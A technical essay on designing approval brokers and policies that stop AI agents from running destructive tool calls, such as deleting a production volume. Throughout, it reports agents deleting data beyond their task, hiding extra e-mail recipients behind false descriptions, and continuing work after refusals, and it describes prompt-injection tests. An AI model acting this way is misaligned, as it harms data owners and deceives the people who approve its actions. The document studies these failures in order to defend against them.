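If a broker skips approval for every tool with a read-only hint, a server could attach that hint to a deletion tool, by mistake or on purpose, and the tool's calls would go through unchecked. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation of an official software kit, extends this warning even to a tool's title.

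The specification lets the client decide which servers to trust. According to the March post, most clients trust any server that has been installed, which is a weak standard for a tool that can delete data. A better standard is whether the company runs the server itself or has reviewed its code. The post also advises relying on deterministic controls for safety guarantees and using hints mainly to improve the user interface. As with the agent's own risk label, a broker can add a check in response to a destructive hint from any server, but it should not remove one because of a read-only hint from an untrusted server.

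Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from the npm packages that users install and run locally, which make up a large part of the official registry. Only 195 started and answered, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of 24 mostly well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%, so a team that has tried only popular servers will probably overestimate how often hints are available. With the cautious defaults, the broker would treat well over half of the tools in the random sample as possibly destructive. This is safe but would produce many needless approval requests unless someone in the company classifies the tools.

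Descriptions can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. This percentage is an estimate because a language model made the comparisons. Ordinary causes include outdated documentation and gradual changes to the code, according to the paper. Most of the inconsistencies concerned what the tool is for, particularly descriptions that promise functions the code lacks, and these don't threaten stored data. The paper's taxonomy also includes undeclared changes to files or settings, which matter much more to a broker.

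Tool names and parameter descriptions can also be unreliable. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them and wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449. The MCP specification doesn't guarantee that tool names are unique across servers, or that server names are unique. The broker should therefore identify each tool by both the tool's name and the broker's own record of the connection. Otherwise a rule for one server's "delete" tool could apply to another's.

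A server may also change its list of tools. The specification recommends that it notify clients but does not require it to. A broker can store the reviewed definition of each tool and treat any changed definition as a new tool. This catches changes to the definition, but not new code behind the same definition on a server that someone else runs. For deleting volumes, the simplest solution is for the broker to call the storage service directly, without a third-party server, and for no other server to hold a credential for deletion.

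### From tool call to request record

The broker first checks each tool call against a closed, typed schema, which lists the operation's arguments and their types. "Closed" means that the broker refuses any call with an argument that is not on the list. For example, the schema for deleting a volume has one argument, the volume's identifier, which is a string in a fixed format. The broker refuses a call that also includes an environment, a risk label or a claim of consent. The agent can send an explanation separately, but the broker keeps it out of the request record.

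ASU refuses unknown arguments in this way. It also allows at most one amount per call and never adds amounts up, so a second figure cannot offset the first in a spending check. A call to a tool without a schema always goes to an approver, with a warning on the card.

Afsar found no serious schema errors in any of the 2,766 tools, so published schemas are a reasonable starting point. But in MCP, a valid schema that requires only that the input be an object accepts any extra fields. Many servers also explain their parameters wrongly, so someone who knows the storage service should write the schemas for destructive operations by hand. This is practical because there are few such operations.

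The next step is to resolve names. ASU turns file paths into absolute paths and, where the action runs on the broker's own machine, follows symbolic links to the real file. It converts e-mail and web addresses to a standard form and stores shell commands as lists of separate arguments. These steps ensure that the record identifies the right object, but they do not establish what the object is for. The record covers the tool, effect, arguments, targets, parties and times, but not which systems depend on a target. A card based on it would correctly show a request to delete vol-81 but omit the one fact that matters, which is what systems depend on vol-81.

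A storage broker therefore has to look up which environments use vol-81, by querying the storage service with its own read-only credential, and put the answer in the record. It shouldn't accept an earlier query result relayed by the agent, because that is text from the model. If the lookup fails, the broker refuses or holds the request, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

The broker then writes the record in canonical form. The same JSON data can appear as many different sequences of bytes, depending on the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. A cryptographic hash would differ each time. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, define a single form. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. For example,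 4.50 becomes 4.5. The canonical record for vol-81 would be one line, broken here to fit the page:

```text
{"agent":"storage-cleanup","expires":"2026-10-07T10:05:00Z",
"issued":"2026-10-07T10:00:00Z","operation":"delete",
"requested_for":"user-17","target":"vol-81",
"used_by":["production","staging"]}
```

The scheme leaves several decisions to the broker:

- It keeps the order of lists. The broker has to sort "used_by" itself, or the same two environments could produce two different hashes.
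- It does not convert between different encodings of the same visible character. An accented letter can be one character or a letter plus an accent, and two names that look identical would then be different strings. The broker should settle on one encoding, or allow only plain characters in identifiers.
- It forbids two fields with the same name in one object. The broker has to reject such input before it does anything else, because one program might read the first value and another the last.
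- It handles numbers only at the precision of a standard 64-bit floating-point value. Whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,991 can lose their last digits, so two long numeric identifiers could become the same number. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings.

Small deviations from the scheme can make a broker reject valid requests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, formats decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checking program written in another language. This error lets no bad requests through, but a broker that often rejects valid ones will lose users.

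From the canonical record R the broker computes the request digest:

h = SHA-256(JCS(R))

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. If "vol-81" becomes "vol-80", or production disappears from "used_by", the digest changes. An approval that includes the digest therefore applies only to this record, so the broker can detect changes made after approval. The record should include only facts that matter to the decision, because a change to any of them changes the digest. If it included the number of bytes on the volume, the digest for a busy volume would change every second.

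In ASU, the user's phone signs a second hash, which combines the digest with the approval's identifier, a single-use random value and the digest of any reusable grant. ASU puts these into a canonical JSON object before hashing them. If it joined them end to end instead, the identifier "12" with the random value "3" would give the same text as "1" with "23", and one signature might be valid for two approvals.

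The digest ensures that everyone has the same statement, but a false record has a valid digest too. Whether the statement is right depends on the lookups.

These steps make the program bigger. ASU has about 5,600 lines of Python, many times more than Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, so it is much harder to analyse completely. Speed is less of a concern, since ASU took 3.5 milliseconds on a laptop to process a call that needed approval, not counting network time or the approver's thinking time.

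### The approval card

A correct record helps little if the approver sees something else. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves it out of its description. An approver who sees only the description would not notice the extra recipient. ASU's card, which the broker generates from the request record, lists both addresses in the title.

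Approval prompts often lack this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a study of 960 approval decisions made by 80 volunteers. Its conventional interface is a prompt that shows none of the call's arguments. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed the code and documentation of ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build orchestrators. By their reading, the runtimes that pass structured arguments to the approver leave the card's layout to the developer, and only OpenClaw comes with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length.

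They also tested elicitation, the MCP feature through which a server asks the user a question. The software kit passed on the server's text unchanged. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced the same question, and both went through once the user accepted. The specification already directs sensitive questions to a different mode, so the result is mainly a warning against using the ordinary form for approvals.

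ASU's cards follow six rules, which would suit most brokers:

- The card shows each value with its type and in quotation marks, so that two different records never look the same.
- It makes invisible or unusual characters visible and shortens long values, with a warning and a way to expand them.
- Argument names that the agent has chosen appear in a separate section with a fixed prefix, so the approver cannot mistake them for the broker's own labels.
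- The title lists every target.
- A warning appears if the call passes program code to an interpreter.
- The agent's explanation stays folded away under a label that marks it as untrusted.

For vol-81, a card along these lines would look roughly like this:

```text
DELETE volume "vol-81"

WARNING: production uses this volume
Used by:        "production", "staging"
                (storage service records, read at 10:00 UTC)
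Requested by:   "storage-cleanup", for "user-17"
Expires:        10:05 UTC

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false):
"unused staging"
```

The card should also show the digest, mainly so that a program or a later investigator can match the card with the record. Few approvers will compare all 64 hexadecimal characters themselves. The broker has to deliver the card by a route that the agent can't write to, because otherwise the agent could replace the broker's text with its own.

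### The AgentDojo tests

To measure how much a broker-written card helps, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks for testing defences against prompt injection. They used 609 pairs of tasks, each combining a user's task with one of 26 harmful tasks requested in planted text. They replayed the correct calls for both tasks through the broker, without a live agent, and inserted the harmful calls just before the last important step of the user's task. In the tests with false descriptions, the agent's text described the call the user expected, while the actual request was for the harmful one.

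All the approvers were simulated. One compared what it saw with what the user's task required. Another believed the agent's text whenever the card showed any. The table gives the share of pairs in which the harmful action succeeded:

| Simulated approver | Agent-written card | Broker-written card | Broker-written card without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
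| Trusts the agent's words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

For the comparing approver, the broker-written card removed nearly all the harm. The 95% confidence interval was 0.42 to 0.65 with the agent-written card and 0.00 to 0.11 with the broker-written one. The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page in the Slack tasks, so no card could have stopped them.

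The comparing approver is better than any person because the simulation gave it the exact card that the user's task should have produced. The fall to 0.03 therefore shows that the broker-written card contains the information needed to recognise the harmful request, but it doesn't show how many people would do so. A third simulated approver, which read only the main fields and sometimes missed differences, was perhaps more realistic, although the researchers had to assume how often it missed them. In a scripted test with a falsely described e-mail, the harmful action succeeded every time with the agent-written card and 10% of the time with the broker-written card.

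The approver who trusted the agent's words gained nothing from the better card as long as the explanation was on it. The researchers' formal proof of the design likewise depends on the assumption that the person decides from the broker's fields. When they removed that assumption, the proof software found an attack in which the explanation describes a payment of 5 to one person while the call pays 500 to someone else. The signature correctly covers the payment of 500, but the user did not understand what they were approving. Explanations may matter less to other approvers. In a separate test with 15 language models, removing the explanation hardly changed their decisions once they could see the broker's fields.

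Leaving out other details also lets more harmful actions through. Some payment systems show the user only the payee and the amount. When the descriptions were truthful and the approver sometimes missed details, a card of that kind let through 20% of the harmful actions, compared with 6% for the full card, because it didn't show an e-mail's subject, text or extra recipients. The full card worked equally well on the user's phone and on the agent's own machine, but none of the tests involved an attacker who controlled that machine's display.

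These results support using a broker-written card when the agent's description differs from its request. In the vol-81 case, the agent accurately describes its request as a deletion. But it is mistaken about how vol-81 relates to production, and the approver can discover this only if the broker has looked it up.

### Showing the purpose without trusting the explanation

The explanation can mislead the approver, but removing it can hide the purpose of the request. An approver who sees only "delete vol-81" may not know which task it belongs to, or may refuse useful work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, partly supports this concern. Its participants cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the system allowed it.

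The ASU tests don't resolve this question. There were no wrong refusals across all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, but the simulated approvers already knew what the user's task required, which a colleague on call who gets a card doesn't.

The objection shows that approvers need to know the purpose of a request, but the agent doesn't have to supply it. The broker can show the user's original instruction, provided it comes from the user's own session or the company's ticket system. For vol-81, the card could include the line "Task from user-17: remove staging volumes that nobody uses", and the approver would see at once that the volume does not fit the task. The broker can also use its own records to show whether a usable backup exists, so the approver knows whether anyone could undo the deletion.

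The agent can still give a reason if the broker can check it. The form could replace free text with a short list of reasons, such as "unused", "replaced by another volume" or "deletion requested in a ticket". The last two would require an identifier for the broker to look up. "Unused" would mean, for example, that no environment has the volume attached and nobody has read from it for 30 days. The agent's reason for deleting vol-81 fails that check because production uses the volume, and the broker can find this out before it sends anyone a card.

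A fixed list won't cover every case, because the agent sometimes notices something that is in no record, such as an error message suggesting that a volume is damaged. For deletions, it seems best to leave the agent's explanation off the card at first and let the approver open it after reading the broker's facts. Approvers will have to open it more often in unusual cases, and some may still believe it even if it is wrong, but they will at least have read first that production uses the volume.

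## Deciding which actions need approval

An approval card helps only if the right requests reach an approver. Destructive actions go through unchecked if the policy sends too few requests, but approvers stop reading the cards if it sends too many. Rules therefore have to settle most requests, and they need a workable definition of a destructive action.

### What makes an action destructive

The word "delete" in a tool's name is a poor guide. Deleting a temporary file harms nobody, while an update that overwrites a customer table can be as bad as deleting it. It is more useful to ask about the action's effects:

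- **Can someone undo it?** The answer depends on who can do so, for how long and with how much work.
- **How much does it touch?** One volume is different from forty, and a volume can hold a few test files or a whole database.
- **Does it affect others?** An action may stay within the agent's own workspace or reach customers, other teams, money or physical equipment.

Undoing an action is often possible but laborious. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that gave the outcome, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. Overwriting was more common than deletion (44% against 39%), so a policy that covers only deletions would miss the larger group. The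 remaining 17% were leaks of secrets, which nobody can undo, so even reading a file can fail the first test.

A single risk can be enough to require approval. Deleting vol-81 removes only one volume, but production depends on it, so customers would notice at once even if the company could restore the data later.

### Tools, calls and shell commands

A broker may have to apply these tests to a tool, a single call or a shell command, and it needs different information for each.

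Whether a call needs approval depends partly on the worst the tool can do, which someone can work out once, when the company adds the tool. It also depends on the call's arguments and the current state of the target, because the same tool can delete a forgotten test volume or vol-81. The request record gives the broker these facts.

A shell command is harder to classify because its argument is a program. A two-word command may start a script that starts another script, and the effect depends on what those files contain when they run. The broker therefore may not be able to predict the effect from the full text of the command.

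### Letting a model label the tools

A company can label a dozen tools by hand, but with several hundred it may want a model to do it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well this works. Yan's program passes each tool's name, description and input schema to Claude Sonnet 5, which labels the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on others.

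Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, for three people to label independently. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of those 100 tools and got the main action right for 90.0%.

The lower figure is more relevant to a broker, because the second measure ignores missing secondary labels. For example, if a synchronising tool mainly copies files but also deletes any that are missing from the source, a model could label it "modify", leave out "delete" and still count as correct. The model's labels matched exactly for 72.5% of all 120 tools, compared with 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete" in names and descriptions.

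Yan also simulated a rule that blocks a whole category of action. Because some tools were mislabeled, the rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in the category and stopped 4% of those outside it. Sending tools to the user when the model reported low confidence in their labels reduced the share that could pass without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

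Most of the mistakes were confident ones. If the model confidently labels a deletion tool as "modify", the call matches a rule that allows modifications instead of the rule against deletions, and it runs. No approver receives a card, so nobody can correct the mistake. Yan's program also stores each label, so the same thing happens on every later call. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, without stored labels, five of them received different action labels from one run to the next. In normal use, such a tool would keep whichever label it got first.

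The test set was deliberately difficult, so the error rate for ordinary tools is probably lower. But the people saw only the same descriptions as the model, and descriptions can be wrong. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The broker can let a label add a check, but a person should confirm any label that removes one, as with hints from an untrusted server.

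### Why filters on shell commands fail

Many orchestrators try to recognise dangerous shell commands by their text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 120 such rules in about 4,700 lines of code when Zhong and colleagues examined it. They count 52 reports in which this kind of filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. No list can cover every way to write a deletion, and an approved command can do something different in another directory. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats "~" as that directory.

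Asking the user about each command doesn't solve the problem, because the prompt shows the same text. In 31 reports, people approved commands whose effects they could not have worked out from the prompt. In 80 reports, they had switched approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Overly strict rules can also lead users to turn protections off. One user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

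The study is better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail, and these figures don't measure how often agents damage files. The reports come mostly from GitHub issues, where people write about things that went wrong, and 83 of the 290 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. An agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its work.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the check from the command to the file system, which handles every file operation whatever command caused it. Their system, YoloFS, works as follows:

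1. The agent runs a command on top of YoloFS, which stores all changes separately and leaves the real files alone.
2. If the command tries to open a file that the rules mark "ask", YoloFS holds that access until the user decides. If no answer comes in time, it denies the access.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changed files for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot.
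4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither, and it cannot change the access rules.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code check, did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task, by stopping to ask the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source directory and treated this as normal. The user could still reject those changes, because YoloFS had not yet applied them to the real files.

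On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. So checking effects can reduce interruptions as well as damage. But the 11 projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a final review easy. In a session with hundreds of changed files, the user may overlook the same deletion the agent accepted.

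YoloFS also can't hold back a request to a cloud service. A script can request the deletion of vol-81 from the storage service without changing any local file. The broker can stop such a script without interpreting shell commands, because the script has no credential for deleting volumes.

### Allow, refuse or ask

A rule in the policy has a condition on the request record and one of three outcomes: allow, ask or refuse. Several rules may match the same request, so the policy also needs an order of precedence. If allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and refuse as 2, the safest choice is

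decision(R) = the highest outcome among all rules that match R.

When several rules match an action, the strictest one applies. People can therefore read each prohibition on its own, since no other rule can cancel it. Yan's program works this way, and it asks the user if no rule matches or the labelling fails.

The usual alternative is to let the most specific rule win. YoloFS does this for file paths, which makes it easy to protect a whole directory and open one folder inside it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework that also tries specific rules first. Its central rules apply to every agent, regardless of what the agent requests or its task requires.

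SEAgent's rules can depend on what happened before a call. The system builds a graph of the information passing between agents, tools and databases. One rule blocks a sensitive write if unfiltered text from outside reached the agent earlier in the same round, a connection that can't be detected from the call alone. With labels that people had checked, no attack succeeded against SEAgent in AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two sets of prompt-injection tests.

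SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, which is an unsuitable default for deletions. The default makes sense if agents exceed their task only when hostile input leads them to, as Ji and colleagues assume, but the agent at PocketOS apparently deleted the volume without any such input. SEAgent also lets the user choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a specific permission that overrides the general prohibition. This is convenient, but it means the rules are not strictly mandatory.

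Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has safer defaults. According to its documentation, Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Since March 2026, companies have been able to use Cedar for agents through AgentCore, an AWS product that checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

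Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, so the broker has to construct the third outcome itself. A rule for the vol-81 example could look like this:

```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.used_by.contains("production") }
unless { context.approved };
```

The broker first submits the request with "approved" set to false. If Cedar returns Allow, the deletion can go ahead. If it returns Deny, the broker submits the same request with "approved" set to true. A second Deny means that approval couldn't make the action acceptable, so the broker refuses it. If Cedar instead returns Allow, the request should go to an approver. The broker must set this field itself and never copy it from the agent. The "unless" clause only lifts the prohibition. It doesn't grant permission, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* points out, so a separate permit rule must still match.

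If a rule causes an error, Cedar skips it. Suppose the record for vol-81 has no "used_by" field because a lookup failed. The condition above then produces an error, Cedar skips the prohibition, and a general permit rule could allow the deletion without approval. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because a single faulty rule could otherwise block every request in a working application. That is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but a broker for deletions should refuse the request, which it can do because Cedar lists the errors in its response.

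When no rule covers a request, the broker can ask for approval if it has identified the operation and found the facts about the target. Otherwise it should refuse, because the approver would have to guess from the card.

### Limits across many requests

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total. AWS's documentation gives the example of a rule that lets one employee make refunds of less than $500. Ten refunds of $499 all pass. (The stated requirement was "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly blocks a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but it shows why people should test rules at their boundaries.)

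Cedar cannot add up the refunds. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, the language leaves out loops and stored state so that decisions are fast and programs can analyse the rules. The broker therefore has to keep the running total and include it in each request to the policy engine. For deletions, a rule could require

S + x ≤ L,

where S is the amount deleted in the past 24 hours, x is the size of the volume in the new request and L is the limit.

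Several details determine whether this works:

- The broker has to reserve x before the deletion starts and release it only if the deletion definitely failed. Otherwise two simultaneous requests can both read the same S and together exceed the limit.
- The period should be the past 24 hours, not the calendar day. With a daily reset, an agent could use the full limit just before midnight and again just after.
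- The total should belong to the person or task behind the request. If each agent has its own total, an orchestrator with five sub-agents has five times the limit.
- A second limit should cover the number of volumes, because small volumes can hold important data.

When a request would exceed a limit, the broker should ask for approval instead of refusing. The approval card should show the cumulative total, because an approver who sees only the latest 40 GB volume has no reason to object.

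### Who may change the rules

The agent must not be able to edit the policy, but a fixed policy may not fit a task whose needs become clear only as the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write and update the rules while a separate program controls what the updates can do.

Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. The system checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. A model writes the initial policy from the user's task and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. If the new policy P′ satisfies

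A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

it allows nothing new, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison, so even a model that has fallen for planted instructions cannot widen the policy unnoticed.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approver in that test accepted every proposed expansion, so the result reflects how well the model wrote the rules and doesn't measure what the approval step added. Progent also isn't designed to stop harmful actions that fall within what the task requires. If the task is to delete unused staging volumes and the model classifies vol-81 as one, it may well write a rule that allows the deletion.

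A company can put fixed rules of its own above the ones the model writes. Progent checks a call against the model's rules only if no fixed rule covers it, so to protect production, the company has to explicitly forbid deletions there. The model's rules also can't override a fixed rule that allows a call, so fixed rules should allow little more than reading.

People who edit rules also need to compare the old and new policies. AWS describes a rule that allows bulk discounts unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old rule blocked, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. AWS's analysis tool marks the new version as "more permissive". A broker could require a second person's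 approval for every change marked this way.

The tool compares only the rules, so it won't notice if someone changes a decision by relabelling a production volume as staging.

### Making the action reversible

The broker needs fewer approvals if the storage service can undo deletions. Railway's API now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the PocketOS incident as the reason for the change. At least one other customer had lost a volume through the API before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, someone asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

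The simplified code that Abdelwahab published delays deletion by default and calculates when the real deletion should take place. According to an automated reply in another forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is effectively frozen during the waiting period, and nobody can attach it or browse its files normally. To recover it, an administrator follows a link that Railway sends by e-mail at the time of the deletion.

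For vol-81, such a delay would save the data but not prevent the outage. Production would lose access to the volume immediately and regain it only when an administrator used the link. People would notice that outage, but if the volume instead held records that someone opens once a quarter, the 48 hours would probably pass before anyone missed them. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% noticed only later.

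The delay also has a drawback. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. A provider could reasonably offer one, but the broker would then have to control forced deletion, since that would be the destructive action.

Restoring a snapshot loses everything written since it was taken, which for a busy database may include hours of orders. The snapshot must also survive the deletion. At PocketOS, the backups were on the same volume as the data, according to ITPro. Staging a change avoids both problems because the original stays in place until someone commits the change. Staging suits files better than a shared production database, where other programs keep writing while the change waits.

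An approver has to recognise a mistake before the action runs, but a reversible action can still be undone if someone notices the mistake in time. For storage, it makes sense to make deletions reversible before requiring approval, because reversal also covers deletions that an approver wrongly allowed. Approval is still necessary for deletions that would interrupt a service and for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending customer data to an outsider.

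### A policy for the storage service

In the vol-81 example, suppose the storage service keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The company could start with the following policy. If an action matches several rules, the strictest one applies. The numbers are invented.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List volumes or read their records | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Delete a volume that is linked only to staging, attached to no machine and unread for 30 days | Allow | Reversible for 48 hours and unlikely to affect anyone |
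| Delete a volume that production uses | Ask | Would interrupt a service |
| Delete a volume when the total for the past 24 hours would exceed 10 volumes or 200 GB | Ask | Large combined effect |
| Remove a deleted volume before the 48 hours are over | Refuse | Makes the deletion permanent |
| Delete a volume's last usable backup | Refuse | Removes the means of recovery |
| Change the policy, the volumes' labels or the 48-hour period | Refuse | Would let the agent weaken the checks |
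| Any request for which a lookup fails | Refuse | The approver would have to guess |
| Any other known operation | Ask | No rule covers it |
| Any unknown operation | Refuse | The broker cannot describe its effect |

The request to delete vol-81 matches the rule for production, so it goes to an approver. If someone later added an overly broad rule that allowed the agent to delete any volume linked to staging, vol-81 would match that rule too, but the broker would still require approval.

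Suppose the agent finds twelve old staging volumes of 40 GB each, and each meets the conditions for deletion without approval. The broker allows the first five deletions, which reach the 200 GB limit. The sixth would raise the total to 240 GB, so the broker asks for approval. If the volumes were only 2 GB each, the broker would first ask at the eleventh deletion, which would exceed the limit of ten volumes.

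If an agent requests approval to delete seven 40 GB volumes one at a time, the approver sees seven nearly identical cards. The broker can instead accept one request for all seven, check each volume separately, and show them on a single card with the total of 280 GB. If one of them is in use by production, the broker must list it first, or the approver may miss it among the six harmless ones.

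## Asking a person to approve

The policy sends the request to delete vol-81 to an approver, and the easiest person to ask is user-17, who gave the agent its task.

### Choosing the approver

User-17 knows what the clean-up was meant to achieve and can probably answer at once. But user-17 also wants the job finished and may not know that production uses vol-81. The destructive reset in *Agents of Chaos* went wrong because the requester was asked to approve it.

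The volume's owner is a better approver for a deletion than the requester. Here the owner is the team that runs production, which knows what depends on the volume and would have to deal with any outage. The broker should look up the owner in the company's own records and never let the agent name an approver. If the owner is away, the approval card should go to a named deputy, not to the requester.

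Separation of duties means that the person who requests an action is not the person who approves it. Companies use it for payments, so that no employee can both request a transfer and release it. It is hard to maintain in small companies, where the requester and the owner are often the same person. This hardly matters for a staging volume, but for a production volume a colleague should decide, even if they know less about it, because they have no stake in finishing the task.

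Requiring two people to approve makes sense for a deletion that nobody can reverse, such as one at a provider that keeps no deleted copies. Each person should get the card separately and answer before seeing the other's decision. Otherwise the second person may simply follow the first instead of checking the deletion independently.

### The channel and the lifetime of an answer

Like the card, the approver's answer must come through a channel that the agent can't write to, which rules out a "yes" in the agent's own chat. A one-time code typed there is not much better, because it doesn't identify the action and the agent could use it for a different request. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail but then tried to verify the owner by asking an account that might have been compromised.

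The broker should therefore send the card to a signed-in page or a phone that the approver registered in advance. Registration also needs protection, because the agent could register itself as the approver if an unused account accepts the first device that registers. Kodathala and colleagues' test broker, ASU, requires the first registration to include a one-time token that the user receives through a channel the agent can't access.

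A request's time limit should reflect how quickly people answer. In the example, the request for vol-81 expires after five minutes, which is realistic only if someone is on call. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to projects on GitHub. The median time from submission to review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a reviewer's record and 13.5 hours in the later half. Reviewing code is less urgent than answering an approval card, but anyone running a broker that relies on colleagues with other work should expect delays of hours.

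A long wait is safe if the facts on the card are fresh. When the approver opens an old request, the broker can repeat its lookups, write a new request record and show a new card. The approval then needs to last only a few minutes and cover only one deletion. If nobody answers, the broker should treat the request as refused.

A refusal also needs a defined scope. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The study recommends letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A storage broker could offer "refuse this deletion" and "refuse all deletions for this task". It can enforce the second option on every deletion route it controls.

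### Harm that builds up over several steps

An accurate card can still hide the harm in a request if the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would disclose the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

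Suppose an approver lets a clean-up agent detach a production storage volume on Monday for maintenance, and on Tuesday the agent asks to delete it. The storage service's records no longer link the volume to production, so the approval card accurately shows no link. The approver would need to know that the agent removed the link the day before.

The study proposes a ledger that a separate program keeps without relying on the agent's account. The program records each call with its actual arguments and effects, and it tracks where data came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the program ensures that

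L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L(z) is the set of sources that z may contain data from. The new file inherits every source of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This causes some false alarms, but the program won't silently forget that report.csv came from the raw rows.

Before a consequential action, the program compares the action's combined effect with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the history is incomplete, "unknown". The approver sees the restriction in the user's own words, the exact pending action and a single statement of the consequence, with links to the events behind it. For the invoices, the approver reads that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor. The statement doesn't include a verdict on whether this breaks the rule, so the approver still has to judge.

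### Testing what approvers need to see

To test this interface, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful, involving e-mail and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The simplest version gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's restriction and a chronological log of all events. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

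| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

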